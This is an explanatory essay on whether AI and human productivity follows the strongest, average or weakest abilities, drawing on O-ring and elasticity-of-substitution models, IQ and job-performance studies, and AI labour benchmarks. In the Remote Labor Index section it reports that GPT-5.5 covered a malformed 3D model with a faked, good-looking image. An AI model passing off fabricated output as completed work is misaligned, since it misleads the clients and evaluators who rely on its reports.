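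If the eight abilities were unrelated, only one researcher in 256 would be above average on all of them. If a shared factor accounted for half of the variation in each, as in the earlier calculation about leading on every ability, one in nine would be. Positive correlations between abilities therefore make very productive people more common under Shockley's rule.

The publication data are better evidence that the factors multiply than that there are eight of them. Shockley's distributions were roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of people's output followed a bell curve. Products of many independent factors tend to have this shape, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and such sums tend toward a bell curve. But Zener closely fit the same data with only three factors, each spread evenly between zero and a maximum. With n such factors, the highest possible output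 is 2ⁿ times the average, so three factors give a maximum of 13 papers at Los Alamos, while eight would give about 410. But eight factors that each varied less could produce much the same spread as Zener's three, so the data can't show how many there are.

They can't show that abilities are the cause either. Commenters on the Dynamic Ecology post point out that early success brings money and assistants, which bring more success, and that this process also leads to a few people producing most of the output. Another commenter notes that a researcher who writes badly can find a co-author who writes well. Such collaboration weakens the effect of a single low factor, and companies can do the same by combining AI models with different strengths.

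### Kremer's O-ring theory

The economist Michael Kremer gave multiplication its best-known economic form. The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, writes the expected output of a firm as

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

- **n** is the number of tasks, with one worker on each.
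- **q₁ to qₙ** are the workers' skills. A worker's q is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after they have done their task.
- **k** is the amount of capital, such as machines and buildings, and **α** determines how much extra capital adds.
- **B** is the output per worker, with one unit of capital, when everyone does their task perfectly.

A worker with a q of 0.95 could ruin the product one time in twenty, or always reduce its value by 5%. Firms can't make up for low quality by hiring more workers. For example, two mediocre chefs don't cook as well as one good one.

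Small differences in skill have large effects in this model. If every worker in a ten-task firm becomes 5% more skilled, output rises by 63% with the same capital. Skilled workers also waste less of the capital they use, so employers profit from giving them more. With that extra capital, output roughly doubles if α is one third. Kremer uses this to help explain differences between countries that seem too big to come from skill. He cites a study of early twentieth-century cotton mills in which one New England worker did as much as nearly six workers in Greece, Japan, India or China, with the same equipment.

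The model also predicts that firms will put people of similar skill together. Suppose two firms each make a product with two tasks, and the four available workers have skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If each firm hires one good and one poor worker, each product keeps 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of its full value, for a total of 0.90. If one firm hires both good workers and the other hires both poor ones, the total is 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. Kremer points out that secretaries earn more at investment banks than at retail banks, as the model predicts, though he allows for other explanations. By the same reasoning, a very reliable AI adds most where people or other machines already do the remaining tasks well.

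In the O-ring model, when all tasks start at the same quality, perfecting the last one raises the product's value by the same proportion as perfecting each of the others. With ten tasks at 0.95, the product retains 60% of its full value. Perfecting each task raises that value by about 5%, from 60% to 63% for the first and from 95% to 100% for the last. Since quality can't exceed 1, an AI far better than people at a task they already do well would improve the product very little.

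Reliable workers can matter more because they make longer processes possible. If each task preserves 95% of a product's value (a q of 0.95), the product loses half its value after about 14 tasks. At 0.99 it takes 69 tasks, and at 0.999 it takes 693. Kremer shows that firms with more skilled workers choose more complex technologies for this reason. If AI made far fewer mistakes than people, some of its impact might come from products that nobody makes today because they have too many steps.

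### Ten tasks and the elasticity of substitution

Economists use a more flexible formula to cover the whole range from easy to impossible substitution. It is called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, function:

Y = (a₁x₁^r + a₂x₂^r + … + aₙxₙ^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

- **Y** is total output.
- **x₁ to xₙ** are the amounts of each task that get done.
- **a₁ to aₙ** are weights that add up to 1 and show how much each task counts.
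- **σ** is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a firm that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more of it relative to the other.

As σ grows very large, r approaches 1 and the formula approaches an ordinary weighted average. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches a product of the tasks, each raised to the power of its weight. When σ is below 1, the scarcest task holds back output, and when σ is zero, that task alone determines output.

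Suppose there are ten equally weighted tasks, all starting at 1. An AI raises nine of them to 100, and later raises the tenth to 100. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, so the formula averages the reciprocals. Before the tenth task improves, nine of the reciprocals are 0.01 and the other is 1, so their average is 0.109 and output is 1/0.109, or about 9.2.

| Rule | Output with nine tasks at 100 | Output with all ten at 100 | Gain from the tenth |
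|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks add up | 90.1 | 100 | 1.1 times |
| Tasks multiply, with equal exponents | 63 | 100 | 1.6 times |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 9.2 | 100 | 11 times |
| Elasticity 0.3 | 2.7 | 100 | 37 times |
| Weakest task decides | 1 | 100 | 100 times |

The last ability brings a jump only where tasks substitute poorly for one another, and progress before the jump can look unimpressive. At an elasticity of 0.5, speeding up the first task a hundredfold raises output by only 11%. Output reaches about twice its starting level after five tasks and 4.8 times after eight. Someone who extrapolated from these figures without knowing how many slow tasks were left could badly underestimate the effect of the last one.

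But a system that is a hundred times as productive at every task produces a hundred times as much under all five rules. Shockley's rule instead gives a more than proportional increase, because it multiplies eight factors, each with an exponent of 1, so doubling every factor multiplies output by 2⁸, or 256. Under his rule, a 50% gain on one hurdle multiplies output by 1.5 whether it comes first or last, so there is no jump at the end. People who expect a disproportionate impact from AI may therefore be relying on more than proportional returns to being better at everything, or on the removal of a final bottleneck, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

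The hundredfold gains also have to be gains in work done, such as checking a hundred times as many contracts per day. A rise in benchmark points or ECI units can't go into the formula until someone finds out how much more work it represents.

The tenth task may be a step that ability can't speed up, such as waiting to see whether patients in a drug trial relapse or waiting for a planning authority to decide. If the elasticity is 0.5, output then never passes 10, however fast the other nine tasks become, and if it is 0.3, output never passes 2.7. With equal exponents there is no ceiling, and raising nine tasks a millionfold would raise output about 250,000 times. Kelly argues that cells grow at their own speed, but this severely limits the impact of AI only if the elasticity is below 1.

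### Weak links in economic growth

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti think it is well below 1 for the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a working paper whose March version warns that its numbers may change, ask what would happen if machines did some tasks infinitely well and everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of national income, output is multiplied by

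(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. Infinite productivity in making it would raise total output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They assume that cognitive work is half of all paid labor, and thus a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in all of it would raise output by just under 20% at an elasticity of 0.3, by 50% at 0.5 and by 238% at 0.75. The gain in output depends at least as much on the elasticity as on what AI can do.

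Jones and Tonetti draw part of their evidence for 0.3 from studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. One review of these studies argues for an average elasticity of 0.3, and two recent papers give 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because a firm that buys more machines can also give them tasks that people used to do.

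They find further evidence in what firms pay for computing. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, and computing has become enormously cheaper. If computing substituted easily for other things, firms would have used so much more of it that its share of income would have risen. The share rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, as we would expect if the elasticity of substitution were low. But the computers of that period could do few of the tasks that AI now does, so the elasticity for AI could be different.

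Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Machines improve faster than people, but the tasks that remain slow soon limit the gains from using better machines on the same tasks. Most of the growth came from moving machines into new tasks. To measure automation, they asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between the improvement rates of machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the evidence that machines improved faster almost disappears.

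They then simulate the future with a model in which automation helps produce new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical rate, growth rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income in that simulation becomes infinite by about 2060, which no real economy could do. In the slower simulation, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same for about 75 years as one that never automates the last 3% of tasks.

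Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks beliefs about weak links explain most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) shows how wide the gap is. He found much of a talk by Jones sensible, but he expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario in the version of Jones's work he read. He thinks automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

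Low elasticity slows benefits but can make harm easier, so an AI with very uneven abilities could do great damage long before it could bring large benefits. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that someone who wants to damage a chain has to break only one link, so an AI that was superhuman only at software could help a criminal attack the financial system. In the ten-task example, cutting one task to a hundredth of its level lowers output by 10% if tasks add up, but by 91% at an elasticity of 0.5.

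### What people do with the time they save

In the ten-task example, the person doing the tenth task works no better after AI takes over the other nine. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) drop this assumption in *O-Ring Automation*. A worker in their model divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks, and the qualities of the tasks multiply, as in Kremer's theory. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others, which they call the focus mechanism.

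Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the algebra, assuming that the quality of a task is proportional to the time spent on it. Suppose a job has ten tasks and the worker spends four hours a week on each, which gives a quality of 1. If machines do k of the tasks at quality θ, output is

θ^k × (10/(10 − k))^(10 − k)

The second part is the product of the quality of each remaining task. The table shows the case where the machines are as good as the worker was (θ = 1).

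| Tasks automated | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 8 | 32 |
| 6 | 10 | 39 |
| 9 | 40 | 10 |
| 10 | none | 1 |

Machines can help even when they are worse than the worker. With five tasks automated, output falls below its original level only if the machines are less than half as good as the worker was.

In this model, full automation doesn't necessarily maximize output, even if machines do every task better than the worker originally did. Suppose the machines are twice as good as the worker originally was at all ten tasks. Automating everything gives an output of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Automating eight tasks and leaving the worker 20 hours for each of the other two gives 6,400. The firm might still replace the worker to save the wage, but it would produce less.

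These numbers are far too large to be realistic, because quality doesn't keep rising in proportion to time. A radiologist who looks at a scan for ten times as long won't be ten times as accurate. The machines in the model also have a fixed quality, whereas a real AI can spend longer on a hard task. The mechanism is still plausible for work in which people are short of time, such as preparing a legal strategy. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans connects it to a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Whether that means more work for lawyers or fewer lawyers depends on how much more legal work clients want when it becomes better and cheaper.

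Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may automate tasks in bundles even if the technology improves smoothly, since automating one task changes the value of automating another. A reader of Imas's post argued that a firm has little reason to pay for automating one task out of twenty if it still needs the employee for the other nineteen, but a strong reason to automate the last remaining task. The reader concluded that people in such jobs could become steadily more valuable until firms suddenly no longer need them.

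### Chains of steps that nobody checks

Results also depend on the order of the tasks. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) treat production as a sequence of required steps. A data scientist might define a question, find the data, analyze it, draft a report and present the results. If AI does the three middle steps, the data scientist can check each one or check only the draft. Demirer and colleagues use the term "chain" for a run of steps with a single check at the end.

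Suppose an AI does a task in three steps, taking no time and getting each step right with probability p. Every check takes 30 minutes and always catches errors, and work that fails a check has to start again from the previous check. Checking each step separately takes 90/p minutes on average, while checking the three as a chain, with one check at the end, takes 30/p³. The chain is faster when p is above about 0.58.

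| Chance of getting a step right | Three separate checks | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 180 minutes | 240 minutes |
| 60% | 150 minutes | 139 minutes |
| 90% | 100 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 99% | 91 minutes | 31 minutes |

The chain becomes faster once the AI is right about 58% of the time. At that point, the person makes one check instead of three. The total time doesn't jump, but each further gain in reliability saves three times as much time as an equal gain did just before. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better AI may have little effect for a while and then lead firms to reorganize abruptly.

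Chains can also change who should do a step. If a person is slightly better than the AI at a middle step, a firm may still do better to leave it to the AI, because giving it to the person breaks the chain and adds another check. If the AI can't do a step at all, a person has to do it, which splits the chain in two when the step is in the middle but leaves the rest intact when it is at the end. Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can hand over research, examples and slides as one block of preparation, but a tutor uses the same skills in between exchanges with a student. An AI with uneven abilities is therefore less useful in tutoring, even if it can do the same share of the steps.

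They found patterns consistent with this in data on American occupations and on how people use Anthropic's Claude. The steps that AI carries out tend to be next to each other. AI does a smaller share of the steps in occupations where the suitable ones are scattered, even when the number of suitable steps is similar. When nearly the same step appears in two occupations, AI is more likely to do it in the occupation where AI also does the neighboring steps. But a GPT model put the steps of each occupation in order, so the results depend on how accurate that order is, and neighboring steps may also be alike in ways the researchers didn't measure.

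### Reorganizing around the weak step

The usual reply to arguments about weak links is that when most of a process becomes cheap and fast, firms find it profitable to move people and money to the slow part, or to redesign the process to depend less on that part. This makes substitution easier in the long run than in the short run.

In the ten-task example, suppose one person did each task before AI took over nine of them. If all ten people move to the tenth task and do ten times as much of it, output at an elasticity of 0.5 is 53 instead of 9.2. If nobody moves but a redesign halves the weight of the tenth task, output rises to about 17 and the ceiling rises from 10 to 20.

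Jones and Tonetti's estimate for cognitive work also changes if people move between jobs. With everything else held fixed, they estimate that infinite productivity in cognitive work would raise total output by just under 20%. If the displaced office workers took the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48%, still at an elasticity of 0.3. Many of them wouldn't be as good at first, so under these assumptions the gain would probably fall between the two figures.

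Jones and Tonetti's full model lets firms move workers and automate more tasks as machines improve, so the reply doesn't refute their slow forecasts. But every task in the model is something people have always had to do. A farmer can till the soil by hand, with an ox or with a tractor, but can't skip tilling. In practice, whether firms can skip a task depends on how broadly we define it. Digital cameras eliminated developing film but not producing a picture. An elasticity estimated for narrow tasks may therefore be too low for the broader purposes those tasks serve.

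Reorganization takes time, however. A talk by Jones, written up on the blog survival8 (2026), gives the example of factories that replaced steam with electricity. A steam engine drove one central shaft that ran through the building, while electric motors could go wherever they were useful. Owners had to rearrange their factories to benefit, and changes like this have taken decades. Demirer and colleagues' model similarly separates the short run, when job descriptions and skills are fixed and AI only saves time on existing steps, from the long run, when firms can redraw the jobs. Gans describes a hospital that has to decide, once AI reads its scans, whether advising colleagues and supervising the AI should be one doctor's job or two separate jobs.

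An AI that surpassed people in every ability would also be better at redesigning factories and hospitals, so future delays may be shorter than past ones. It could find ways to run a drug trial with fewer patients or to get the same answer from an earlier measurement. It would have less influence over steps that people keep slow on purpose, such as public consultations and jury trials. These would stay as slow as they are now until the people responsible agreed to change them.

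## What ability scores predict about people's achievements

Researchers can check these formulas against people, the only population whose abilities and achievements they have measured for decades. Most of the evidence comes from employers, who compare workers' scores on mental tests with their job performance.

### IQ and job performance

For more than twenty years, the standard figure for the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51. It comes from Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 paper, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods*, which draws on John Hunter's earlier analysis of an aptitude test that American employment offices used. In jobs of medium complexity, scores on that test correlated with supervisors' ratings at only 0.28, which Hunter raised to 0.51 in two steps.

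The first step allows for the fact that supervisors often disagree about the same worker. Hunter assumed that two supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.60, and dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.60 gives 0.36. The second step corrects for range restriction. If employers turn away applicants with low ability, the people they hire differ less in ability than the applicants did, and a narrower range lowers the correlation. The usual correction is

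corrected r = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

where U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. Hunter put U at 1.5, which turns 0.36 into about 0.50, close to the published 0.51.

In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that the second step was a mistake. Hunter had no applicants' scores, so he used the spread among employees pooled from all the jobs instead. In about 80% of the studies, the people who took the test already had the job, and in the rest employers never saw the scores. Hiring could therefore narrow the range of scores only indirectly, through other methods such as interviews. If an employer's method correlates with the test at 0.5 and 30% of applicants get the job, the spread of scores among employees will still be 90% of the spread among applicants, so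 U will be only 1.11. A later set of 264 similar studies had a U of 1.06, which would raise 0.36 to 0.38.

Sackett and colleagues dropped the range correction, included jobs of every complexity and added European studies. Their average was 0.31, down from 0.51. Three quarters of the fall comes from dropping the correction and the rest from the wider set of studies.

Some psychologists think they went too far. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, point out that studies of applicants and of employees have found similar uncorrected correlations, which suggests that the range of scores is similarly restricted in both. They would estimate the spread of applicants' scores by reducing the national spread by about 10%. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett and his co-authors reply that they favor correction when the necessary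 information exists, but that most studies don't report how employers chose their workers. The true figure for those older studies is probably somewhat above 0.31, since some restriction is likely, but there is no good evidence that it was as severe as Hunter assumed.

Another objection, which Cucina and Hayes make in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, is that supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of performance. In another set of studies that Hunter collected, ability correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but at 0.49 with hands-on tests, in which workers are scored as they carry out parts of the job. Neither figure is corrected for range restriction, so the gap doesn't depend on the dispute over that correction. But a hands-on test measures what people can do for an hour when they know someone is watching, and employers also care what they do in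 an ordinary week. Cucina and Hayes doubt that workers try especially hard on such tests.

The correlation also seems to have fallen over time. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a corrected correlation of 0.22. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, attribute much of the decline to education. Employers now require degrees for many jobs, so applicants for the same job differ less in ability than they used to. If this is right, ability could matter as much as ever for doing the work and still be a poor predictor of which applicant will do it best.

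### What these correlations mean

A correlation of 0.31 means that ability scores account for about 10% of the variance in workers' performance, because 0.31 squared is about 0.10. Predicting each worker's performance from their score therefore makes the average squared error about 10% smaller than predicting the average for everyone.

The share of variance is hard to picture, so the table also expresses the same correlations in two other ways. Both assume that ability and performance follow bell curves.

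| Correlation | Variance explained | Chance that the abler of two workers performs better | Expected performance of a worker two standard deviations above average in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 (Schmidt and Hunter) | 26% | 67% | Better than 85% of workers |
| 0.31 (Sackett and colleagues) | 10% | 60% | Better than 73% |
| 0.22 (studies from this century) | 5% | 57% | Better than 67% |

Even at the highest of these figures, about three quarters of the variance comes from other things, such as experience, effort, health, luck and the quality of the manager. Ability predicts school achievement better than it predicts the newer job ratings. *The relative importance of intelligence and motivation as predictors of school achievement* (Kriegbaum, Becker and Spinath, 2018) reports a correlation of 0.44 across 74 studies. The correlation is probably higher for school partly because schoolwork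 resembles the tests and schools turn away fewer people than employers do.

### Whether specific abilities add anything

Malcolm Ree and James Earles, who studied U.S. Air Force recruits, concluded that mental tests predict success almost entirely through g, the general factor. In a 1994 paper with Mark Teachout, subtitled "Not much more than g", they examined performance in seven Air Force jobs. In every job, g was the best predictor, and adding the narrower abilities that the same tests measured raised the correlation with performance by only about 0.02.

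An increase of 0.02 is less trivial than it looks. To raise a correlation from 0.42 to 0.44, the part of the narrower abilities that is independent of g must have a correlation of about 0.13 with performance, since √(0.44² − 0.42²) is 0.13. The method also favors g. It first attributes to g everything that g can predict and then measures what the other abilities add, so any predictive power they share with g is attributed to g. As a result, g would come out ahead even if it only summarized the abilities and didn't cause them. More recently, researchers have argued that the older studies mostly used narrow abilities that correlate strongly with g, which left little for those abilities to add. They expect abilities less closely related to g to add more.

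Comparing people who already do the same job also hides one of the main effects of specific abilities, their influence on the kind of work people take up. To see that effect, researchers have to follow people from childhood into different careers.

### The most able 1 percent

In the early 1970s Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, began giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a test for college applicants. Many of the most able children get nearly everything right on tests meant for their age, but the SAT is hard enough that their scores differ. His project, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, later led by David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, has followed its participants for decades.

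Researchers divided participants in the top 1% of ability into quarters by their mathematics score. As adults, the top quarter had earned more doctorates and patents, had published more scientific papers and were more likely to have very high incomes than the bottom quarter. If scores follow a bell curve, the top quarter averages about 11 IQ points more than the bottom quarter. Differences in ability therefore still predict achievement among exceptionally able people, contrary to a popular belief that extra ability stops mattering above an IQ of about 120.

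The study can't show how much of this achievement was due to ability. High scorers may also have had more encouragement and better teaching, and universities use the same kind of test to choose students. Lubinski, Benbow and Gregory Park dealt with part of this problem in 2008 by comparing people with the same level of degree. Those with higher childhood mathematics scores still had more patents and scientific publications. But even in the top quarter of scores, most people had no patent.

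In 2007 the same three researchers reported on 2,409 participants whom the study had followed for more than 25 years. They calculated each child's total SAT score and "tilt", the mathematics score minus the verbal score. A child with 650 in mathematics and 450 in verbal has the same total as a child with the scores reversed, but their tilts are 200 and −200. The total helped predict whether participants achieved something notable, and the tilt predicted the field. Participants who tilted toward mathematics were more likely to hold patents or university posts in science, while those who tilted toward verbal ability were more likely to publish novels or hold posts in the humanities.

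The evidence on achievement supports both sides of the dispute over whether intelligence is one quantity or many. A person's total score predicts how much they achieve, but it would not distinguish a future novelist from a future engineer. A tilt toward verbal or mathematical ability might also partly reflect interests, because children who enjoy mathematics practice it more.

### Ability and motivation

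Psychologists have long assumed that performance depends on ability multiplied by motivation, so that either one achieves little without the other. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*. They obtained original data or new analyses from earlier researchers, and their main test covered 40 samples with 8,507 people. They first predicted performance from ability and motivation as separate factors, then added the product of the two.

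Adding the product of ability and motivation raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance only from 0.56 to 0.58. Ability accounted for 60% of the variance that the full model explained, motivation for 31% and the product for 9%. In actual jobs, rather than training courses and laboratory tasks, the product accounted for 17%, and ability and motivation mattered about equally.

If performance is the product of ability and motivation, ability should make more difference among motivated people. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that people with one standard deviation more ability performed 0.22 standard deviations better when motivation was low, 0.24 when it was average and 0.25 when it was high. Under pure multiplication, the effect of ability is proportional to motivation, so these figures would mean that highly motivated workers are only about 4% more motivated than average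 ones. Real differences in motivation are probably larger than that, although inaccurate questionnaires would make them look smaller. In 25% of the separate analyses, ability clearly mattered less among more motivated people.

Vancouver, Carlson and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Moderated Multiple Regression*, objected that the method credits the separate effects with variance that may belong to the product. They recommended testing whether the product is statistically significant. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues, in *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects*, applied that test to 69 sets of data and found that the product was not significant in 90% of the analyses. Many of the samples were too small to detect a modest effect reliably, so this result is weaker evidence than the measurements at different levels of motivation.

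Supervisors' ratings are unlikely to explain why ability and motivation appear to add rather than multiply. If supervisors give one extra point for each doubling of output, their ratings follow the logarithm of output and will look additive even when ability and motivation multiply. But the product of the two accounted for even less of the explained variance in objective measures of performance (4.5%) than in subjective ones (17.9%).

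The finding is good evidence that ability and motivation do not strongly multiply each other's effects among ordinary employees. It is much weaker evidence about exceptional output, the kind Shockley's eight-hurdle model describes, because adding and multiplying give similar results when there are few factors and people differ little on each. The table compares someone who is ahead on every factor with an average person whose output is 1.

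| Lead on every factor | Two factors, gains add | Two factors, multiplied | Eight factors, gains add | Eight factors, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.25 | 5.0 | 25.6 |

No realistic study of job performance could distinguish 1.20 from 1.21, the two predictions for a 10% lead on two factors. The difference would be obvious for a 50% lead on eight factors, but few people are that far ahead on everything. The study also tested only one product, ability times motivation, whereas most of Shockley's hurdles are specific skills, such as choosing a problem or writing up the result. Testing his model would require measuring each skill separately and comparing the scores with how much people publish.

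### Why these results may not carry over to AI

All these figures describe differences within the human range, so a forecast about a system far beyond that range has to extrapolate. At a correlation of 0.31, a worker ten standard deviations above average in ability would be expected to perform 3.1 standard deviations above average, but nobody has ever observed such a worker. The relationship could flatten because the job offers no way to do better, or steepen because the worker can do things that no human can. The results from the top 1% suggest that it doesn't flatten within the range psychologists have studied.

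Employees are also a selected group. Vancouver and colleagues imagined two people failing to lift a barbell, either because neither is motivated to try or because both are paralyzed, and pointed out that multiplying ability by motivation correctly predicts failure in both cases. Van Iddekinge and colleagues accepted this but replied that such people don't exist in real organizations, because employers don't hire people with no ability to do the work, and people with no motivation quit or lose their jobs. That is a fair reply about employees, but AI models can have abilities near zero. GPT-5 got no points for storing long-term memories, and companies used it anyway. Finding that ability and motivation have additive effects among people who all meet a job's minimum requirements doesn't show that other strengths can make up for such a gap.

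A correlation between ability scores and achievement compares people who work under similar conditions, so it can't show how much those conditions hold everyone back. If every laboratory must wait a year for the same equipment, the most able scientists may still publish the most, but making all scientists more able might not produce many more discoveries. Some achievements are also competitive. A university with one post to fill will hire one person however good the applicants are, so the advantage ability gives one applicant isn't a gain for the whole field.

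No human leads on everything. If abilities correlate at 0.5, someone whose mathematical ability is one in a million, or about 4.75 standard deviations above average, has an expected level on any other ability of about 2.4 standard deviations above average. That is higher than 99% of people, but in a population of a million, nearly 9,000 others would be higher. Even people with outstanding scores in both mathematics and language have only one working life, and most spend it in one field. A company could run copies of the same AI as an engineer and a novelist at once, so the link between tilt (being relatively stronger in mathematics or language) and career might matter much less for AI than for people.

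## How gains in AI scores have translated into work and research

Several researchers have measured what AI does in real work, so they no longer have to guess from human careers how AI scores turn into results. If results depend on a model's best scores, a model that is excellent at one thing should already be changing the work that relies on it. If they depend on its average, usefulness should rise with general indices such as the ECI. If they depend on its weakest ability, a model should be of little use until its developers fix that ability.

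### One model, two tests of paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs collected 240 projects that freelancers had sold on Upwork, including floor plans, animated advertisements and musical arrangements. The AI gets the client's brief and files. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three people then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, the best AI passed on less than 3% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later passed on 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects, compared with six for the first leader.

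OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports that the model matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations. The same model completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares how the two tests work.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Where tasks come from | Projects that clients paid for | Tasks that experts devised |
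| Typical output | 3D models, video, audio, designs | Text and office files |
| Average time for a human | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5's result | 6.3% | 84.9% |

Brand and Burnham thought the projects' length and multimedia output both held models back. The Center for AI Safety has since found that success on its projects doesn't fall as they get longer, so multimedia is the better explanation. In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model and then used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of the room.

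A weak ability therefore limits results only in work that needs it. Poor handling of 3D software, for example, ruins an architecture project but does not affect an insurance report. Neither test shows that a model could do a whole job, because each task comes with complete instructions and the AI never has to question a client or deal with a company's other business.

The failures on the Remote Labor Index only partly fit a bottleneck account. Scale Labs analyzed early failures and found that 36% involved incomplete work and 18% involved corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files. In those cases, a single fault could spoil otherwise good work. But the most common problem, in 46% of failures, was amateurish quality, which looks more like a general lack of skill than a single fault.

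Average scores predict which models complete more projects, at least among the three newest models on the index. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists those models' scores on Artificial Analysis's general index and its version of GDPval, which rates models against one another.

| Model | General index | GDPval rating | Freelance projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.8 | 1,494 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.7 | 1,600 | 8.3% |
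| Claude Fable 5 | 59.9 | 1,760 | 15.8% |

The models rank in the same order on all three measures, but a five-point difference on the general index corresponds to two and a half times as many completed projects. Small gains can have this effect if a client rejects anything with a serious fault. Suppose a project has ten parts and a model gets each part right 76% of the time. It will complete 6.4% of projects, or 15.5% if its success rate on each part rises to 83%.

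Part of the increase comes from better working conditions. The first models had an hour per project, while these three had up to 24 hours, better software and a second AI to criticize their drafts. Fable 5's budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two, because it costs more to run.

A higher average doesn't guarantee better work of every kind. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the general index but about 45 points lower on the GDPval rating. With that gap, Astra's work would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol's. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have stopped too early on tasks it could have done better.

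### Sudden surges or broad gains

If one weak ability were blocking many tasks, fixing it should make a model suddenly succeed at all of them. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for such sudden gains in text-based tasks from a U.S. government list of occupations. People with experience of each job rated more than 17,000 answers from over 40 models. A rating of 7 out of 9 meant a manager would find the answer minimally sufficient without edits.

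Mertens and colleagues measured how steeply models' success rates fall as tasks get longer. In a "crashing wave", models nearly always succeed at tasks below a certain length and nearly always fail at longer ones, so each improvement adds successes only in a narrow band of tasks. In a "rising tide", success falls gently with length, and each improvement helps a little on tasks of every length. They found a rising tide. At the average success rate of 60%, making a task ten times as long lowers the chance of success by only about 8 percentage points. For tasks of three to four hours, success rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

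This is evidence against treating a task as a series of steps in which any error ruins the result. If every hour of work carried an independent 10% risk of ruining the result, success would fall from 90% on a one-hour task to 35% on a ten-hour task. Success on the freelance projects doesn't decline with length either. But hours of human work are an imperfect measure of the number of steps, because designers spend much of their time on fiddly details that software can finish in seconds. Success does fall steeply with length on METR's research and software tasks, perhaps because more of their steps depend on earlier ones.

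How much of the work AI can do also depends on the standard the work must meet. Mertens and colleagues fitted a formula to all the models together. It estimates that an answer to a one-hour task has a 63% chance of being minimally sufficient, a 52% chance of being at least average and a 28% chance of being superior. A manager who needs superior work would therefore find the same models far less useful. Even at the lowest standard, someone has to find the roughly 37% of answers that aren't good enough.

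The results are preliminary and leave out much of the economy. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to choose tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, which excluded most physical work. The newest models in the study date from 2025.

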